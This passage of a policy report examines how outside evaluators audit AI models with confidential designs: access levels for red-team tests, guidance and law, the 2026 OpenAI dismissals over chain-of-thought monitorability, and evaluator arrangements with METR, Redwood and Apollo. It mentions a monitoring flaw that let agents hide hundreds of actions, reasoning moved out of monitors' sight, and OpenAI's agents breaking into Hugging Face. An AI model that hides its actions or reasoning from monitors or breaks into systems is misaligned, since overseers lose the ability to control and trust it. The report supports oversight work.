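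An auditor who has the weights can follow gradients to find harmful inputs more efficiently, alter the model's internal representations directly, and look for the parts of the network that produce a behaviour. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. Casper and colleagues add a category called outside-the-box access, which includes the code, documentation, training data and internal test results. An auditor can use these to design tests for the system's likely weak points. A gray-box attacker would hope to get much of the same information from an insider.

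Their evidence shows that more access allows stronger tests. It doesn't measure how many serious failures real black-box audits have missed, or how many of those an auditor with access to the weights would have found.

A developer might object that wider access creates the risk the audit is meant to reduce, because every auditor becomes another insider, like the contractor in the Mythos case. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors run computations on a model without being able to copy it. These safeguards would do more to protect the weights than to protect design details that an auditor can remember.

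Few attackers will ever have the weights, so an audit that reports only the white-box figure can fairly be called unrealistic. A staged test avoids this problem by reporting how well the system does against each kind of attacker, so the owner can decide which kinds to worry about.

For many language models, a black-box test may be enough to show that a system is insecure, since prompt injection and other serious attacks work without inside knowledge. An owner whose system fails this test can begin repairs without paying for more elaborate ones. But if the attacks fail, the reason may be only that the testers didn't know enough about the system.

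Auditors with full, white-box access can also miss flaws in a model, because methods for interpreting a network's internal workings are still limited. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose both the access they had and the methods they used, so that readers can judge how much confidence a passing result deserves.

### What guidance and law require

In April 2024, the US National Security Agency, with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else. The guidance would suit the bank if the vendor had built the whole fraud detector. The agencies recommend hiring outside security experts to audit a system and try to break into it when it is ready for use, and fully evaluating each new version of the model that replaces an old one.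 The guidance sets no fixed interval between audits and has no legal force.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Act leaves the details to other documents, chiefly the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies may sign as a way to show that they comply.

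The code is more specific about access. Its signatories agree to give access to unreleased weights only to people and software that need it, and to audit that access at least every six months. They must also plan for insider threats, and the code's security measures include background checks, independent reviews and break-in attempts by friendly attackers. But these rules are mainly about weights. A signatory could audit access to its weights twice a year and never check who knows how its filters work, even though that knowledge was far more useful to an attacker in the invented test.

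Neither document sets out a staged-disclosure test, and the code probably wouldn't cover the bank, since it only adapted a public model for its own use. The bank could still borrow the six-month limit for access reviews and follow the agencies' advice to test after every change of model. It would also make sense to repeat the attack test when the bank changes its defence, when someone who knows the defence leaves, and when researchers publish a new attack on the base model, since any of these can immediately make the last result out of date.

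## How can staff raise concerns and outsiders check a model whose design is confidential?

Keeping a model's architecture secret may also hide it from people who need it to judge whether the model is safe. This conflict lay behind a dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 over how much of a model's reasoning anyone can read.

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers read this text, called the chain of thought, to monitor AI agents. Suppose the bank lets an agent approve refunds, and a second program checks the agent's chain of thought for signs of trouble. The agent's developer then changes the architecture so that the agent does more of its reasoning in internal numbers and writes less of it down. The text may look as orderly as before but contain less of what led to each decision. The bank would be relying on a weaker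 check without knowing it, and people who knew about the new design would be best placed to warn it.

A competitor would also want to know about the change if it makes the model more capable. An attacker might too, since he could use it to estimate how much of the agent's planning a monitor can see.

Evaluators can test part of a model's safety without learning its design. They can give the model tasks that require a hidden plan and count how often a monitor detects the plan from the model's notes. But if they don't know the architecture, they may choose tasks on which the model happens to write everything down, and overestimate how well the monitor works.

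### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account, which Hindustan Times carried. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among its co-authors.

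By the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, and by August he and others had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

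Korbak had another reason to be in touch with Greenblatt. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR conduct a limited inquiry, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak, who worked on the inquiry for OpenAI, says he messaged Greenblatt on the company's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", but also voiced concern about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later,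 OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the researchers after an investigation, or that Korbak had used Signal. They disagree about whether anyone mishandled confidential information and why the company acted. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI told the network it had found a pattern of misconduct in how people with access to confidential data handled company research, but didn't specify what information was involved. In a later statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, and that the company forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising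 concerns.

All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they allegedly mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to The Information.

The researchers say they were given different reasons in person. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak says OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job", and believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he took this to mean he was being accused of leaking.

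Wang's case seems to have been about something else. She says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, later opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company didn't have a problem with the access itself, so it's unclear what the company objected to. If Wang's account is right, an ordinary access review should have fixed the problem long before anyone was dismissed.

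The public evidence can't settle who is right. The researchers had criticised the company's direction before it dismissed them, which fits their explanation. But the same work had put them in contact with the outsider whom investigators suspected, according to Balesni, so they would have been obvious people to question about a leak anyway. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secret, and the researchers would struggle to disprove an accusation that nobody has stated in detail.

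The disappearing messages make this harder because they erase the record that might have shown what Korbak and his colleagues told Greenblatt. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice", and they do limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone.

Korbak says former colleagues are now "afraid to talk to third parties" and to raise safety concerns. This is a second-hand report from someone with a stake in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Such fear would be understandable, though, because staff who don't know which conversation got a colleague fired can protect themselves only by avoiding all such conversations. In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to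 stop working with METR.

### Whom staff may legally tell

Confidentiality agreements can't forbid every disclosure, but the exceptions mostly concern reports to authorities, so they give little help to a researcher who wants to discuss a design with an outside expert.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit, and it extends to contractors and consultants. An employer that does not notify a worker of this immunity cannot claim extra damages or lawyers' fees from that worker under the Act.

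The Act's immunity doesn't cover a researcher who thinks a design is dangerous but doesn't suspect that it breaks any law. Nor does it cover describing the design to an independent evaluator who is neither an official nor a lawyer. Even when the immunity protects someone from a trade secret claim, it doesn't by itself prevent their employer from dismissing them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the largest models from dismissing or otherwise retaliating against certain employees who disclose dangers, and from using contracts or policies to prevent such disclosures. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would probably include many safety researchers but not engineers with other duties. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law's requirements,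 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, catastrophic risks include those of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The law's list of incidents includes a model evading its developer's control. But a researcher who warns that a new architecture will make models harder to monitor is describing the loss of a safeguard, and a court might not regard that as a specific danger. The employee also has to report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague covered by the law who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Balesni's discussions within OpenAI might qualify if they met the other conditions, but his contact with Greenblatt wouldn't.

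The European Union's AI Act requires authorities to protect the trade secrets and source code they receive when enforcing it. It also extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers reports inside an organisation and to the competent authorities, and it protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. A private conversation with a researcher is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure.

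| Who hears about the design | Defend Trade Secrets Act | SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public authority | Protected, if in confidence and about a suspected violation of law | Protected for covered employees, if the authority is the Attorney General or a federal one | Protected for breaches of the AI Act |
| A manager or internal channel | Not addressed | Protected for covered employees, under the same conditions about danger or violations | Protected for breaches of the AI Act |
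| An outside researcher or evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not ordinarily protected |
| A journalist or the public | Not protected | Not protected | Protected only in limited circumstances |

Other laws may apply in a particular case, and a company can authorise a disclosure that the law doesn't protect. Staff who talk to evaluators therefore depend mostly on their employer's authorisation and on being able to prove it later.

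### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from the evaluator METR "employee-like access". The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that evidence on the public's behalf and report what they conclude.

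Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly equivalent to what the company's own risk assessment teams have, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

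This is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR has similar publication rights but receives much more information.

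Model architecture is an exception, but the reports differ on whether it is withheld from METR or only subject to redaction. The Reuters account carried by CNA describes it as off limits to METR, along with customer data and legally privileged information. An earlier version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic may redact. Both could be true, since METR might learn some architectural details while examining other things, and Anthropic could then remove them from METR's report. The difference matters because withholding a fact from the evaluator harms an evaluation more than withholding it from the reader.

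Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of new designs seriously weaken monitoring. Evaluators who can read the design recognise 90 per cent of these, and evaluators who can't read it recognise 60 per cent. Both groups wrongly object to 10 per cent of the sound designs. If the evaluators report no problem, the chance that there is one anyway is

with the design: 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 2.7%

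without the design: 0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 10%

If the evaluators read the design and the company only redacts it from their report, the figure is still 2.7 per cent, provided readers know that the evaluators saw it. If readers think it equally likely that the evaluators did or didn't see it, their figure is about 6.5 per cent. An evaluator's right to say what it was and wasn't shown is therefore valuable, even if it can't describe the design.

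METR said its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The day before the announcement, METR had also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments.

Every evaluator with this much access is a possible source of leaks. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models, and in May, someone had probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it regarded both as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A developer that shares its architecture with an evaluator therefore depends on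 the security of the evaluator's computers as well as the trustworthiness of its staff.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's best-known report on Anthropic came out on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, but under different terms. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work had begun well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it. The report is therefore a poor test of whether Anthropic will keep its redactions narrow under the October terms.

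For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that the company had made redactions and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

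According to passages quoted in the newsletter thezvi, METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal staff surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed material from it for the public version.

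Readers can still learn something definite from what remains. METR estimates that, since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. More broadly, METR puts the overall acceleration at a factor of around 2, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

The benchmark figure has a little outside support. Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR attributes its own higher figure to newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. But Anthropic supplied the data for both figures, and readers can't test the unreleased models.

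Outside readers have even less evidence for judging METR's claims about causes and forecasts. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, and found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, according to thezvi, so readers can't see whether METR overlooked one. METR concedes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Another competent group might therefore have drawn a different conclusion from the same material.

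METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In a companion review of the company's August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of a weak staff survey. So Anthropic lets METR publish criticism, but readers can't judge whether the evidence the company removed would have strengthened the criticism.

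McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This argument is about copying, not attacks on Anthropic's models. It is a reasonable defence of withholding a training technique, but outsiders can't judge whether it also justifies withholding most of the best evidence, because they don't know what that evidence was.

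### OpenAI's two pilots

OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to examine its systems for monitoring AI agents from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each organisation sent one researcher, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

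The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the repairs. METR had spent three weeks on a similar test at Anthropic in March and also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

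The public learned much less from the OpenAI test than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators also had no independent right to disclose its redactions. A company has good security reasons to withhold the details of a monitoring flaw, especially before it is fixed, but a reader of such a summary usually couldn't tell whether the company had removed those details or an embarrassing conclusion. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

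A newer agreement partly provides it. On 16 November, the evaluation group Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. The last question resembles the one the dismissed researchers had raised about new architectures. Apollo's access has "scoped rules", and OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

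| Arrangement | Who takes part | What limits their access | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, July–August 2026 | One researcher from each | An escort; company devices that stay on site | A broad summary, with redactions they can't disclose independently |
| Anthropic with METR, study of AI research, August–October 2026 | A METR team | A few refused requests; some topics excluded from interviews | Their conclusions, with redactions of any non-public information that they can disclose |
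| Anthropic with METR, embedded team, announced October 2026 | Six METR employees | Architecture, customer data and privileged information reportedly off limits | Findings without a veto, with narrow redactions that they can dispute |
| OpenAI with Apollo, announced November 2026 | Six Apollo employees, for four months | Scoped rules of access | Public reports, including the conditions and limits of the work |

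The Apollo pilot suggests that OpenAI hasn't withdrawn from outside evaluation in general, as the researchers feared it might. But it doesn't show whether staff now feel free to talk to the evaluators, because a company can admit six outsiders and control their access while its employees are still afraid to volunteer information.

### Rules for talking to evaluators

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may interact with auditors. The rules could specify which subjects staff may discuss, which channels they may use, how long they must keep messages, and who can approve exceptions. If Balesni's permission to talk to Greenblatt had specified what he could send, the two sides would have written terms to compare with his messages. A retention rule would have settled whether disappearing messages were acceptable before anyone used them.

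Written rules can also silence people. If a researcher needs his manager's approval for every conversation with an evaluator, the manager can stop a complaint about his own project. The private staff interviews METR proposes would help, provided the company can't find out afterwards who said what. The rules would have to exempt reports to public authorities in any case, because the law protects those.

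A company could also tell selected members of an evaluation team about the architecture, instead of excluding the whole team. In the earlier illustration, a secret known to 20 people had a 9.5 per cent chance of leaking in a year. Telling all six members of the team would raise that to 12.2 per cent, and telling two would raise it to 10.4 per cent. The two could then tell their colleagues whether the design affects the monitoring tests, without explaining how. They would need enough expertise to judge this without their colleagues' help, and their colleagues would have to trust their judgment.

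The on-site rules in OpenAI's first pilot come close to those of a secure review room, where evaluators can read sensitive documents but can't take copies away. Such a room protects source code better than it protects a short technical idea. Escorts also make it harder for staff to speak privately, so a company that escorts evaluators while they read documents should let them interview staff without an escort.

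None of these measures lets the public check an evaluator's reasoning. The right to dispute redactions helps a little, because a company that removes too much risks a public complaint, but readers who can't see the redacted passage can't judge who is right. They learn more from a specific list of what was removed. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had redacted, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. SB 53 has a comparable rule for the safety documents that developers themselves must publish, though not for evaluators' reports. Developers may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can, and keep the full text for five years.

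Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The public accepts those inspectors' findings without seeing the banks' accounts, but the inspectors work for a public authority, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

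Bank inspectors also apply fairly settled standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no such standards exist for the risk of losing control of AI. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. In her view, companies don't yet make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. To develop such standards, researchers need to see and criticise one another's evidence, which they can't do if each evaluator gives an opinion on material that nobody else can read. The argument is persuasive for evidence about how models behave, but weaker for the details of an architecture, unless a safety conclusion depends on them.

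If a developer redacts its evidence, a public authority could read the unredacted version and decide whether the redactions were justified. Thezvi repeats a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for such material. The European Commission already has some such powers under the AI Act. It can demand technical documentation from the provider of a general-purpose model and, if that isn't enough, evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code where necessary. Its officials would then know the secret too, but the Act's confidentiality rules would bind them.
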